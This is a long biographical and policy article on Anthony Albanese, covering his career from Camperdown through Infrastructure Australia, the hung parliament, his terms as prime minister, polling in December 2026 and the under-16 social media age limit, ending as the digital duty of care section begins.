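# Anthony Albanese: political career and approach to artificial intelligence

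## Early life, party work and ministerial career to 2013

Anthony Albanese, the 31st Prime Minister of Australia, has held office since 23 May 2022. He has led the Australian Labor Party, the centre-left party with historic ties to the trade unions, since 2019 and has represented the inner Sydney electorate of Grayndler since 1996. Before becoming leader, he worked mostly on party organisation, parliamentary procedure and infrastructure. He held a technology portfolio only once, for eleven weeks in 2013.

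Australia's federal Parliament has two houses. The leader who commands a majority in the House of Representatives, where each member represents one electorate, becomes prime minister and forms the government. Bills must also pass the Senate, where every state has the same number of seats and governments seldom have a majority. Voters for the House rank the candidates. If nobody wins more than half of the first preferences, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until somebody has a majority. Accounts of Australian elections therefore give both a party's primary vote, which is the share of voters who rank it first, and the two-party-preferred vote, which is the split between Labor and the Coalition (the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, Labor's main opponent) after lower preferences are counted. All Labor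 members of the federal Parliament belong to the caucus, which chose the party leader on its own until 2013. Most of them also belong to organised factions that bargain over posts, and Albanese's is the Labor Left. In National Cabinet, which dates from 2020, the prime minister and the state and territory leaders agree on joint policy. It cannot make law, so parliaments must still pass any legislation its agreements need.

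### Camperdown, the bank and the party

Albanese was born in 1963 and grew up in council housing in the inner Sydney suburb of Camperdown, where his mother, Maryanne, raised him on a disability pension. The Australian Labor Party's official profile, *Anthony Albanese*, opens with the council house, and he has used his upbringing politically since he entered parliament. In *Anthony Albanese Maiden Speech* (1996), he told the House that he remembered Liberal governments letting pensions fall behind inflation, and that his politics "as a democratic socialist" came from his own life.

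Albanese went straight from school to a job at the Commonwealth Bank, then owned by the federal government. The Parliament of Australia's biography, *Hon Anthony Albanese MP*, dates the job to 1980 and 1981. He worked at the branch on the University of Sydney campus, where his first task was to persuade customers to switch from paper passbooks to a cash machine, with a target of one in five. He described this work in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech on AI he gave when he returned to the university in July 2026. His mother had encouraged him to take the job because a publicly owned bank seemed to offer thirty years of security.

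Albanese was the first in his family to go to university. He studied economics at the University of Sydney, finished in 1984, and won a place on the Students' Representative Council. According to Karen Middleton's 2016 biography, he ran for its presidency in 1983 and lost to Belinda Neal, later a Labor MP. He had joined the Labor Party in 1979, while still at school, and was president of Young Labor in New South Wales from 1985 to 1987. His group there sided with the "Hard Left", a part of the Left with ties to the Communist Party of Australia and the anti-nuclear movement.

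From 1985 to 1989 Albanese worked as a research officer for Tom Uren, a minister in Bob Hawke's government and a veteran of the Left, who became his mentor. Uren focused on urban policy and had run the Department of Urban and Regional Development under Gough Whitlam in the 1970s. In 1996 Albanese still cited that department as the model for how a national government should plan.

In 1989 John Faulkner left his post as assistant general secretary of New South Wales Labor to enter the Senate. The Right controlled the branch, so this was the most senior job the Left could expect to fill. The Left's two wings fought over it, and Albanese won narrowly with Hard Left support. He stayed six years, then spent a year as senior policy adviser to the state premier, Bob Carr.

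### Grayndler

Jeannette McHugh's retirement left the federal seat of Grayndler open at the March 1996 election. Labor had won 63 per cent of the primary vote there three years earlier, which would normally have made the seat safe. But a Labor government had opened a third runway at Sydney Airport in November 1994, and the inner west was under the flight path. A new single-issue party, No Aircraft Noise, had just won almost 24 per cent of the primary vote in the state seat of Marrickville. Malcolm Mackerras, a well-known election analyst, predicted that the party would win Grayndler.

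No Aircraft Noise came third, with 13.6 per cent. Albanese's primary vote was 50.5 per cent, 12.6 points below Labor's previous result but about 360 votes more than half, so he did not need preferences. He won 66.4 per cent of the two-party-preferred vote, a swing of 6.4 points against Labor, which lost badly nationwide. By 1998, No Aircraft Noise's vote had fallen to 3.7 per cent.

Albanese spent much of his first speech on the runway, which he called "an act of vandalism against the urban environment of inner Sydney". It had cost $243 million to build, and he expected insulating and buying homes to cost far more than the $270 million allocated. He wanted fewer flights over the inner west and public money for a second airport in western Sydney. He used the runway to argue that governments should separate capital from recurrent spending in their budgets, because annual accounting otherwise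 crowds out assets that would pay for themselves over decades. He also called for a minimum rate of company tax, and named multiculturalism and reconciliation with Indigenous Australians among his main concerns as a member.

That November, Albanese (1996) proposed in *Private Members' Bill* a legal limit on hourly aircraft movements at the airport, as he had promised in the campaign. John Howard's Coalition government legislated its own cap of 80 an hour the following year. Albanese's six years as transport minister ended without a decision to build the second airport, and a Coalition government chose the site, Badgerys Creek, in 2014.

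His other long campaign concerned superannuation, Australia's compulsory system of retirement saving. When a member of a fund died, the law automatically treated a surviving husband, wife or heterosexual de facto partner as a dependant. A same-sex partner had to prove financial dependence, and could end up with nothing. Albanese first raised this in the House in December 1996 and introduced a bill in June 1998. *Superannuation (Entitlements Of Same Sex Couples) Bill 1999* was his third attempt (Albanese, 1999). The government, which controlled the timetable, would not allow time to debate the bill.

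In *Superannuation (Entitlements Of Same Sex Couples) Bill 2001*, Albanese (2001) explained that the fourth version of the bill would redefine "spouse" to include same-sex couples who lived together and had become financially dependent on each other. He had left out Commonwealth public servants because a private member's bill could not reduce government revenue, but he promised that a Labor government would add them. The bill would therefore not have helped someone in the position of Greg Brown, whose late partner had worked in the public service for about 17 years, even though Albanese held up Brown's legal fight as the reason for reform.

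In 2004 the Howard government offered a partial reform that opened benefits to people in "interdependent" relationships. Albanese (2004), in *Superannuation (Entitlements Of Same Sex Couples) Bill 2004*, objected that couples would still have to prove their interdependence and would miss out on tax concessions for spouses. He had also noticed that the government's own anti-terrorism bill counted a "same-sex partner" as close family. By his count that year, he had made 23 attempts in the House to change the law, none of which succeeded. Labor changed it once in government. Faulkner, Albanese's predecessor in the party office, introduced the bill for the Commonwealth's own schemes (Parliament of Australia, 2008), which Albanese's versions had left out.

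### Infrastructure Australia

Labor won the November 2007 election under Kevin Rudd, and Albanese became minister for infrastructure, transport, regional development and local government. He kept the infrastructure and transport portfolios until September 2013. His main project was Infrastructure Australia, an advisory body that another Labor frontbencher had promised in 2005.

The states build most roads and railways, but the federal government helps to pay, and federal ministers are tempted to fund whatever helps in marginal seats. Infrastructure Australia was meant to fix this. In *Infrastructure Australia Bill 2008*, Albanese (2008) wanted a national audit of what the country lacked, followed by a priority list that would last beyond a single electoral cycle. The new body put into practice the argument of his first speech.

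The Australian National Audit Office's *Conduct by Infrastructure Australia of the First National Infrastructure Audit* describes the selection process. States and other proponents submitted projects. A small office under an Infrastructure Coordinator judged how well each project fitted national goals, then checked the proponent's benefit-cost ratio, which is the estimated value of a project's benefits divided by its costs. A twelve-member council chaired by the businessman Sir Rod Eddington settled the list, and ministers decided what to fund. The published method made the ratio the "primary driver". Under a stricter rule in the 2008 budget papers, only projects that cleared a minimum rate of return should get public money.

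In the first round, in late 2008, the office recommended 28 projects for further consideration, but the council published all 94 projects on the shortlist and did not minute its reasons. The final list, in May 2009, had nine "priority" projects that had passed every test and 28 "pipeline" projects, most of which had no ratio or a faulty one. The government announced money for seven of the priority projects and ten of the pipeline projects, which is hard to reconcile with the rule in the budget papers. The auditors considered the framework robust and the office's analysis rigorous, but they criticised the council for listing projects its published method did not allow for and for keeping poor records of why.

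Another weakness was the body's limited independence. *Infrastructure Australia Amendment Bill 2013* (Pyburne, 2014), a briefing for members of Parliament, explained that Labor had promised a statutory authority but created a body inside Albanese's department. The minister appointed the coordinator and could dismiss him, the staff were departmental employees, and the body evaluated investment proposals only at the minister's request. Pyburne worried that a minister could influence the contents or order of the list by pressuring the coordinator.

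Speaking from opposition in *Infrastructure Australia Amendment Bill 2013 Second Reading*, Albanese (2013) said that Labor had given itself no power to interfere. By Pyburne's account of the Act, this was an overstatement. Albanese was more accurate about the Coalition's replacement bill, which would have let a minister forbid the evaluation of whole classes of project. Pyburne also thought a minister could use the bill to exclude public transport.

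Some of the harshest criticism came from Albanese's own party. Lindsay Tanner, Labor's finance minister until 2010, argued in 2012 that the government was handing out infrastructure money "irrespective of merit". Gladys Berejiklian, the Liberal transport minister in New South Wales, wanted federal backing for Sydney's North West Rail Link and complained that Albanese and the coordinator were the only people who did not see it as a priority.

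Labor built a great deal of infrastructure. *Embracing Australia's infrastructure challenges* (Leigh, 2010) put the early commitment to roads, railways and ports at $36 billion. In 2013 Albanese listed the projects he said Labor had "delivered", including $7.9 billion for the Pacific Highway, $5.7 billion for the Bruce Highway in Queensland, the Regional Rail Link in Victoria and light rail on the Gold Coast. Some projects on the list were not yet in use. The Hunter Expressway opened later, and the Moreton Bay railway near Brisbane, first promised in 1895, carried no passengers until 2016. By Albanese's count, Labor had allocated funding to all 15 of Infrastructure Australia's priority projects. The industry was pleased with him. *Hon. Anthony Albanese MP*, a profile by the tourism and transport lobby group TTF, lists awards as aviation minister of the year in 2010 and infrastructure minister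 of the year in 2012.

He also ran a grants program for local facilities, part of the stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2009, according to the Australian National Audit Office, cabinet accepted his recommendations for 137 projects worth about $550 million. Dorizas, reporting on the audit for the trade publication Government News, wrote that applications from Labor electorates had a higher approval rate than those from Coalition ones, though each side's share of the money matched its share of seats. The department had abandoned its eligibility checks partway through, and the guidelines never stated the selection criteria. In a 2010 media release, *Regional & Local Community Infrastructure Program Audit*, Albanese replied that the auditors had raised no concerns about the merits of any funded project, and that elected councils had nominated them all. Both claims may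 well be true, but the auditors were criticising how he chose among the nominated projects.

In 2014, out of office, Albanese tried to bar federal funding for any project worth $100 million or more until the minister had a cost-benefit analysis from Infrastructure Australia. The amendment, which was tougher than the rule he had worked under, failed. In *Anthony Albanese should take his own advice on infrastructure*, Terrill, of the Grattan Institute think tank, argued that he should revive it as prime minister. Terrill noted that Labor had just promised $2.2 billion for a Melbourne rail project that Infrastructure Australia had not properly assessed.

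### The hung parliament and the leadership contests

From February 2008 Albanese was also Leader of the House, the minister who decides the order of government business and when to bring on a vote. The role is mostly administrative when the government has a majority. In June 2010 Julia Gillard replaced Rudd as prime minister, and the election that August left Labor with 72 of the 150 seats. Gillard stayed in office because one Green and three independents agreed to support her on budgets and motions of no confidence, though they made no commitment on other bills. The Speaker votes only to break a tie, so with a Labor Speaker, the government and its four supporters had a majority of 75 to 74 when every member was present.

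Albanese had to assemble a majority for each contested bill by talking to the crossbenchers beforehand, accepting amendments, and delaying bills until they had enough votes. The carbon price passed the House in October 2011 by 74 votes to 72. The next day the government shelved a bill to send asylum seekers to Malaysia because it lacked the votes. Labor's position improved slightly in November when Peter Slipper, a Coalition member, became Speaker, which cost the opposition a vote and gave Labor one back. From July 2011, Labor could pass bills in the Senate with the Greens' support. The parliament passed more than 500 acts. Albanese's official biography credits him with steering one of the largest, the National Disability Insurance Scheme, through Parliament in 2013.

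While holding this majority together, Albanese supported Rudd against Gillard for the Labor leadership. He thought the party had been wrong to remove Rudd in 2010. When Rudd challenged in February 2012, Albanese announced he would vote for him and offered to resign as Leader of the House. Gillard refused the resignation and won the caucus ballot 71 to 31. In March 2013 the minister Simon Crean publicly called for another contest, but Rudd declined to stand. Gillard sacked Crean and gave his regional development and local government portfolio to Albanese, though Albanese had backed Rudd again. On 26 June Rudd defeated Gillard 57 to 45. The caucus elected Albanese deputy leader over Crean, and he became deputy prime minister the next day.

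### Eleven weeks with the broadband network

The change of leader led to resignations, including that of the communications minister, Stephen Conroy. On 1 July Albanese took on broadband, communications and the digital economy in addition to his existing job, which made him responsible for the country's largest infrastructure project.

The National Broadband Network was a plan to replace the copper telephone lines. In early 2008 the government was inviting outside proposals to build a fibre network. In April 2009 it rejected them all and set up a public company, NBN Co, to build the network at an estimated cost of $43 billion. Optical fibre would run to about nine in ten homes and businesses, with wireless and satellite for the rest. NBN Co would sell capacity only wholesale, to any internet provider on the same terms. When Leigh interviewed Albanese in 2010, the company was still preparing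 test sites.

The broadband network was hard to reconcile with what Albanese had argued about choosing projects. Infrastructure Australia had put better broadband first among its seven themes, and he often quoted its view that the importance was "almost impossible to overstate", but the government had committed to this particular network without publishing a cost-benefit analysis. A Parliament of Australia document from October 2009 records the Liberal senator Simon Birmingham asking why the network had not gone through the same assessment and priority listing as other projects.

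By 2013 the rollout was behind schedule. In March NBN Co had cut its target for the number of premises that fibre would pass by the end of June from 341,000 to at most 220,000. Albanese had little time to address the delay, because the election campaign began on 5 August, five weeks after he took the job, and the caretaker convention then ruled out major decisions. He mostly defended Labor's plan to run fibre to the premises. The Coalition's spokesman, Malcolm Turnbull, proposed to run fibre only as far as street cabinets and keep the copper for the last stretch, which would be cheaper and quicker to build but slower to use. Labor lost on 7 September, Turnbull took over the portfolio eleven days later, and NBN Co moved to a mix of technologies that kept much of the copper in use.

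## Opposition, two election victories and the record in office, 2013 to 2026

Rudd gave up the Labor leadership after the September 2013 defeat. Albanese stood to replace him, as did Bill Shorten, a former union leader from the party's Right. It was the first federal leadership contest in which ordinary members could vote. Under rules Rudd had persuaded the caucus to adopt that July, the members' ballot and the caucus ballot each counted for half of the result. The rules also made leaders harder to remove by requiring the signatures of three-quarters of the caucus to force a contest against a sitting Labor prime minister.

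Albanese won the members' ballot by 18,230 votes to 12,196, or 59.9 per cent to 40.1. Shorten won the caucus ballot by 55 to 31, or 64 per cent to 36, and the average of the two ballots gave him 52 per cent. The 86 parliamentarians had the same combined weight as the 30,426 members, so one caucus vote was worth about 350 members' votes. Albanese would have won if four of Shorten's caucus supporters had switched. The Right had the larger bloc in caucus, and some of the Left also voted for Shorten.

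Albanese stayed on the frontbench, again covering infrastructure and transport, and ruled out challenging Shorten after Labor narrowly lost the 2016 election. Shorten resigned as leader after a second, unexpected defeat on 18 May 2019. Chris Bowen, the shadow treasurer, entered the race to succeed him but withdrew a day later, saying he lacked support among party members. Nobody else stood, so Albanese became leader on 30 May without a ballot.

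### A cautious opposition

Shorten had campaigned in 2019 on a long list of tax changes, and Albanese dropped most of them. He also accepted a tax cut that Labor had opposed, the third stage of the Morrison government's income tax package. From 2024, it would apply a single 30 per cent rate to income between $45,000 and $200,000, which favoured high earners. In July 2019 Labor tried to split this stage from the rest, failed, and voted for the whole package. Two years later Albanese promised to keep stage three if he won, and abandoned Shorten's plans to cut back negative gearing and the capital gains tax discount, two concessions that property investors use heavily.

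Albanese mostly supported the government's response to the pandemic. In September 2021, he backed AUKUS, the pact under which the United States and Britain would help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, within a day of its announcement. All this left Scott Morrison, the prime minister, with little to attack. It also meant that Albanese entered office having made several promises about what he would not do, some of which he later broke.

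### The elections of 2022 and 2025

| Election | Labor seats | Coalition seats | Labor primary vote (%) | Coalition primary vote (%) | Labor two-party-preferred vote (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 68 of 151 | 77 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 48.5 |
| 2022 | 77 of 151 | 58 | 32.6 | 35.7 | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 94 of 150 | 43 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

Labor won a majority of two seats in May 2022 with its lowest primary vote since the 1930s. The Coalition's primary vote fell by almost six points, far more than Labor's. Nearly a third of voters put another party or an independent first, and about 62 per cent of those ballots went to Labor through preferences. Labor took ten seats from the Liberals, four of them in Western Australia, and lost two elsewhere. Independents known as "teals", who campaigned on climate and integrity, took another six safe Liberal seats, which put government out of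 the Coalition's reach.

In May 2025 Albanese became the first prime minister since John Howard in 2004 to serve a full term and then win another. Labor had trailed in the polls a few months earlier. Several media outlets attributed the win to Donald Trump, whose tariffs dominated the first week of the campaign, and compared it with the Liberal victory in Canada that spring. The comparison is weak because Canada's Liberals gained about 11 points, while Labor gained two.

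The figures better fit a rejection of the Coalition. Preferences from other parties split almost exactly as they had in 2022, and the biggest change was the Coalition's loss of another four points. Its leader, Peter Dutton, wanted to build nuclear power stations and had to withdraw a plan to order public servants back to the office. His net satisfaction (the share of voters satisfied with him minus the share dissatisfied) was minus 24 a week before the vote, according to The New Daily's *Labor attack dogs on offensive after record poll low* (2026). Labor also had some luck with timing, because the Reserve Bank cut interest rates that February for the first time since 2020. Trump may also have hurt Dutton, since Labor worked hard to link the two men, but the national totals cannot separate that effect from Dutton's own mistakes.

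Whatever the cause, the electoral system magnified it. Labor won 63 per cent of the seats with barely a third of first preferences.

### The first term

Inflation was already rising when Albanese took office and passed 7 per cent at the end of 2022. That December, he and National Cabinet agreed to temporary caps on gas and coal prices, and he recalled Parliament to legislate the gas cap. His government then introduced rebates on household power bills and made medicines and childcare cheaper. The budget recorded its first surplus in 15 years, and by late 2024 inflation had returned to the Reserve Bank's target range of 2 to 3 per cent. Economists correctly objected that rebates lower the measured price of electricity only while the government keeps paying them. Electricity prices rose 25.2 per cent in the year to October 2026 after the rebates ended, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Australian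 inflation hits three-year high* (2026).

His largest defeat was the referendum of 14 October 2023. On election night he had promised to implement the Uluru Statement from the Heart, in which Indigenous delegates asked for a constitutionally protected advisory body, the Voice, followed by treaty-making and truth-telling. Changing the constitution requires a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. The Voice got 40 per cent of the vote and lost in every state. Critics, including some who voted for it, thought he should not have gone ahead once the Coalition opposed it, since no referendum has passed without support from both sides. Others complained that he left the design of the body to later legislation. In August 2024 he gave up on the rest of the Uluru program.

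By then he had also broken his promise on the stage three tax cuts. In January 2024 he cut the lowest tax rate and kept the 37 per cent bracket, which the original plan would have abolished. People earning less than about $150,000 got a larger tax cut than under Morrison's version, while someone on $200,000 got about half as much. The Coalition accused him of lying to voters but voted for the bill. The change was popular, which probably made him more willing to break another promise.

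Albanese delivered most clearly for the unions on workplace law. The first act, in December 2022, let them bargain with several employers at once. Later acts required companies to pay labour-hire workers the same as direct employees, made deliberate underpayment a crime, set minimum standards for gig workers, and gave employees a right to ignore unreasonable contact after hours. Business groups opposed nearly all of these changes as costly and complicated.

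Future Made in Australia, announced in April 2024, committed $22.7 billion over a decade to green hydrogen, solar panels and critical minerals. Danielle Wood, who chairs the government's Productivity Commission, warned that it could create companies that depend on subsidies and lobby to keep them. The legislation requires Treasury to assess sectors before they get support, a safeguard similar in purpose to Infrastructure Australia. Hydrogen has disappointed so far, and several large companies have cancelled projects.

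On climate, Albanese legislated a 43 per cent cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2030 and, in 2025, set a target of 62 to 70 per cent for 2035. He also tightened the limits on the largest industrial emitters with the Greens' support. Environmental groups welcomed the targets but pointed to the coal mine expansions his government approved and his support for more gas production.

Albanese kept the American alliance at the centre of his foreign policy while repairing relations with Beijing. In March 2023 he went to San Diego to settle the AUKUS plan, under which Australia would buy American submarines in the 2030s and then build its own. The estimated cost is $368 billion over three decades. Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, called it the "worst deal in all history", and many in the party worry about depending so heavily on Washington. None of the submarines has arrived, so Australia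 has committed itself financially and diplomatically before gaining any military benefit.

The results with China came faster. Albanese met Xi Jinping in November 2022, ending a long freeze in contact between leaders, and visited China in 2023 and again in 2025. Over two years Beijing lifted its restrictions on Australian coal, barley, timber, wine and lobster. Critics said he had put trade ahead of human rights. The case of Yang Hengjun, an Australian writer who received a suspended death sentence from a Beijing court in 2024, supports that criticism.

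### The second term

Albanese helped found the parliamentary Friends of Palestine group in 1998, but as prime minister he waited until September 2025 to recognise a Palestinian state, alongside Britain and Canada. He had cited assurances from the Palestinian Authority that Hamas would have no role in governing the state. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, condemned the decision. The Greens wanted him to go further by imposing sanctions on Israeli ministers and halting exports of fighter jet parts.

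On 14 December 2025 two Islamic State sympathisers killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach. Jewish groups and the Coalition had been saying for two years that Albanese was doing too little about antisemitism. In January Parliament tightened gun ownership rules, raised penalties for hate crimes and let the government ban hate groups. Albanese at first resisted a national royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, but announced one on 9 January under heavy public pressure. His delay over the inquiry did him more harm than his handling of the laws, which passed quickly.

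He supported the American and Israeli strikes on Iran when they began in February 2026. The war disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and he spent part of the following months negotiating fuel supplies with governments in the region.

The May 2026 budget returned to tax changes Albanese had dropped in opposition. Negative gearing lets a landlord whose costs exceed the rent deduct the loss from other income, such as wages. The capital gains discount exempted half of the profit on an asset held for more than a year. The budget limited negative gearing to newly built homes and replaced the discount, for future gains, with an allowance for inflation. If an investor buys a flat for $500,000 and sells it for $800,000 after general prices have risen by 20 per cent, the taxable gain under the discount would be $150,000. With the inflation allowance, the purchase price counts as $600,000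 and the taxable gain is $200,000. The investor therefore pays more whenever inflation accounts for less than half of the profit. Existing investments stayed under the old rules.

Albanese had ruled out such changes in September 2024 and again before the 2025 election. He conceded that the decision was "not the easy thing" but called it "the right thing" for people trying to buy a home. The economic case is respectable, because the old rules favoured investors over first-time buyers, but the changes plainly broke his promise. House prices have since fallen significantly, but interest rates were also rising, and it is too early to say how much the tax changes contributed. The policy was meant to encourage home building, but the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* (2026) forecast that falling prices and higher rates would weigh on it.

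In April 2026 Albanese refused to tax gas exporters more heavily, despite pressure from within Labor. He chose instead to reserve some gas for domestic use. Most gas from the eastern states leaves through export terminals in Queensland, so local buyers compete with overseas ones. The scheme, which the House approved on the last sitting day of November, would set aside up to 20 per cent of companies' gas. Brown (2026), in *PM gets some scores on the board but it’s only half-time*, noted that Albanese called it a major win but did not say how much energy bills would fall.

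### From the Hard Left to the "radical centre"

Albanese still belongs to the Labor Left and calls himself a progressive. In May 2025 he described his outlook as "progressive patriotism", and he has placed his government in the "radical centre". James Curran, a historian who writes for the Australian Financial Review, wrote that Albanese had gone from being a left-wing critic of globalisation to "a true believer in the American alliance".

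There is plenty of evidence for the drift. In 2015 Albanese said he could not ask others to turn back a boat carrying asylum seekers because he could not do it himself, but in 2022 he campaigned on a policy that included turning boats back. He is a republican but has ruled out a referendum on the monarchy while he is prime minister. AUKUS, the coal approvals and the refusal to tax gas exports disappointed the people who voted for him in the 2013 members' ballot.

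The charge fits his domestic economic policy less well. The Left wanted multi-employer bargaining, the redistribution of the stage three tax cuts and the 2026 property taxes, which partly revived the program Albanese had thought too risky in 2019. He has moved furthest on defence, borders and resources, the issues on which he seems to have judged that Labor loses elections.

### December 2026

One Nation, Pauline Hanson's anti-immigration party, won 6.4 per cent of the primary vote in 2025 and no seats in the House. It now has two seats, one from a byelection and one because the former Nationals leader Barnaby Joyce defected to it. It also won a state byelection in Western Australia in August. The next day Albanese told a Labor conference that "we simply must defeat them", according to The New Daily's *'Dangerous': PM takes aim at One Nation amid latest polls* (2026).

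Sondagio's *Australian federal election polls*, which averages the latest survey from each of eight pollsters, had Labor on 25.8 per cent, One Nation on 25.7 and the Coalition on 24.1 at the start of December. After preferences, Labor trailed the Coalition by 47.7 to 52.3 but led One Nation by 52.9 to 47.1. The Coalition can be third on first preferences and still beat Labor because One Nation's voters tend to rank it above Labor. But it receives those preferences only in seats where One Nation is eliminated before it.

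This makes seat forecasts very unstable. The polling firm DemosAU estimates the winner of each electorate by combining a large survey with data on that electorate. Its model from May to July gave Labor 68 seats, eight short of a majority, and One Nation 60. Its next model, based on surveys in August and September, gave Labor 84 and One Nation 24.

More recent polls are worse for Labor. A Redbridge poll published on 6 December had One Nation on 28 per cent and Labor and the Coalition on 25 each. A Resolve poll published on 7 December, Australian time, had Labor on 25 per cent and One Nation and the Coalition on 26 each. The Queenslander's *Labor primary vote crashes as coalition rises in polls* (2026) described this as the first time since the election that the Coalition had outpolled the government.

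Albanese's own ratings have fallen too. His net approval in Newspoll was minus 27 in September, already worse than Dutton's before the 2025 defeat, and had fallen to minus 31 by late November. Polls differ on whether voters still prefer him to Angus Taylor, the Liberal leader. Brown reported that Taylor finished the parliamentary year ahead as preferred prime minister, but Albanese led in both December polls.

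The economy explains much of this. Consumer prices rose 4.9 per cent in the year to October, up from 4.3 per cent a month earlier, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *CPI rose 4.9% in the year to October 2026* (2026). The Reserve Bank of Australia has raised its cash rate five times this year, most recently on 3 November to 4.85 per cent, the highest since 2008. Xinhua's *Australian central bank raises interest rates to 18-year high* (2026) reported that three of the nine board members voted against the last increase. These rises have added about $450 a month to repayments on a $600,000 mortgage. The bank attributed the inflation partly to fuel prices and the Middle East conflict, but also to pressure on capacity at home and to AI investment, which is driving up the price of technology goods. It does not expect inflation to return to the top of its target range until late 2027,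 a few months before the federal election is due.

On 28 November voters in Victoria ended 12 years of Labor government and left the party with as few as three of 88 seats. The premier, Ben Carroll, lost his seat, and One Nation won 20 per cent of the vote. Pearlman (2026), in *Victoria state election result is a call for change*, called it Labor's worst result in the state in more than 120 years and a severe warning for Albanese. Albanese first suggested that the causes were local, and some were, including Carroll's removal of his predecessor, Jacinta Allan, only months before. By 6 December Albanese was promising to learn from the defeat, and Labor's national secretary, Paul Erickson, was to lead a review. Albanese's explanation stressed the late change of leader, which is also an argument against replacing Albanese himself.

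The rules from 2013 make a challenge difficult, and no rival has declared. The Queenslander's *‘Don’t take anything for granted’: PM reveals poll plan* (2026) reports that Albanese told the ABC's Insiders program that day, "I'll contest the 2028 election but I don't take anything for granted." He reminded viewers that commentators had doubted him at the same stage of the last term. Labor did recover then, but its lowest Newspoll primary vote was about 31 per cent, and interest rates were about to fall.

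## Social media, copyright and the first AI policies, 2022 to June 2026

Apart from eleven weeks as the minister responsible for the broadband network in 2013, Albanese had little to do with technology policy until 2024, when he began campaigning to keep children off social media. He personally championed the resulting law, including at the United Nations. Until July 2026 he mostly left artificial intelligence to his ministers, who proposed binding rules and then dropped them.

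### The under-16 limit

In September 2024 Albanese promised to legislate a minimum age for social media by the end of the year, but did not specify the age. Peter Malinauskas, the Labor premier of South Australia, was already preparing a state law, and Peter Dutton had promised in June to keep under-16s off the platforms. In November Albanese announced that the age would be 16, and National Cabinet agreed. The government introduced its bill on 21 November and allowed about a day for public submissions. Parliament had passed the bill by 29 November with the Coalition's support.

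Under the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024, platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts, or risk a fine of up to $49.5 million. Children who keep an account and their parents face no penalty. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act leaves the choice of technology to the platforms. They must find and remove existing underage accounts, stop children opening new ones, and deal with attempts to get around the checks. They can estimate a user's age from a selfie or ask for a document, but they cannot make government identification the only option. Children can still watch anything a platform shows without a login.

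The obligation took effect on 10 December 2025. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had concluded that it applied to Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The government had planned to exempt YouTube but decided in July 2025 to include it.

Two challenges reached the High Court in November 2026, one from Reddit and one from a Sydney group called the Digital Freedom Project. Both rely on the freedom of political communication that the court has found implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reddit also objects on privacy grounds and argues that it should not be grouped with the other platforms. Anika Wells, the communications minister, replied that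 a child has a right "to be free from harm", as reported in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) by the American network ABC News.

Many researchers doubted that the limit would prevent much harm. More than 140 academics and organisations wrote to Albanese in October 2024 to oppose it. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. Supporters pointed to what children encounter online. In a survey for the government, about 70 per cent of social media users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content and about 14 per cent had experienced grooming, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). A small average effect is compatible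 with serious harm to some children, but the limit can only protect those children if they leave the platforms.

### Whether children left

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Australia has about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many of these must have been spare accounts or ones that children had stopped using, and surveys are a better guide to the effect of the restrictions.

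The largest study is *Early days, early insights* (2026) by the regulator, eSafety, which designed it with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the limit began and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, a net loss of about one account holder in five. Of the children who still had accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Another common explanation was that they had listed their age as 16 or over.

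Barnes and colleagues studied the use of social media instead of accounts, following 408 adolescents over the same period. After three months, more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily social media use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The researchers also compared adolescents just below 16 with those just above it to separate the law's effect from other changes, since the two groups should differ in almost nothing except whether the law applies to them. If the law were working, use would jump at the sixteenth birthday, but they found no reliable sign of this.

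This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because the study's sample size was chosen to detect a gap as large as that between 90 and 45 per cent daily use, and it could easily have missed a moderate effect. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, also cautions that the participants came mostly from New South Wales and reported their own behaviour. The study does rule out the collapse in use that people would expect from a "ban".

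Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing. One unwelcome side effect was that the proportion of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. More encouragingly, the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. A national limit is supposed to help parents refuse an account without leaving their child as the only one in the class who lacks one.

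After three months in which platforms barely enforced it, the age limit has had a modest effect on accounts and no demonstrated effect on children's health. It is still unknown whether it would help if platforms enforced it. In March 2026 the regulator identified failings at five platforms. Some let children repeat the same age check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to $99 million and let the regulator demand documents from the companies. "There are still too many children on social media," Albanese said in AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*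 (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

### The digital duty of care

The Digital Duty of Care Act is meant to make platforms safer for the people who remain on them, which the age limit does not do. The government first proposed it in November 2024, and Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026. Under the older online safety rules, the regulator mostly acted on particular pieces of harmful material. The new law requires companies to look for foreseeable harm in how their services work and reduce it before anyone complains.

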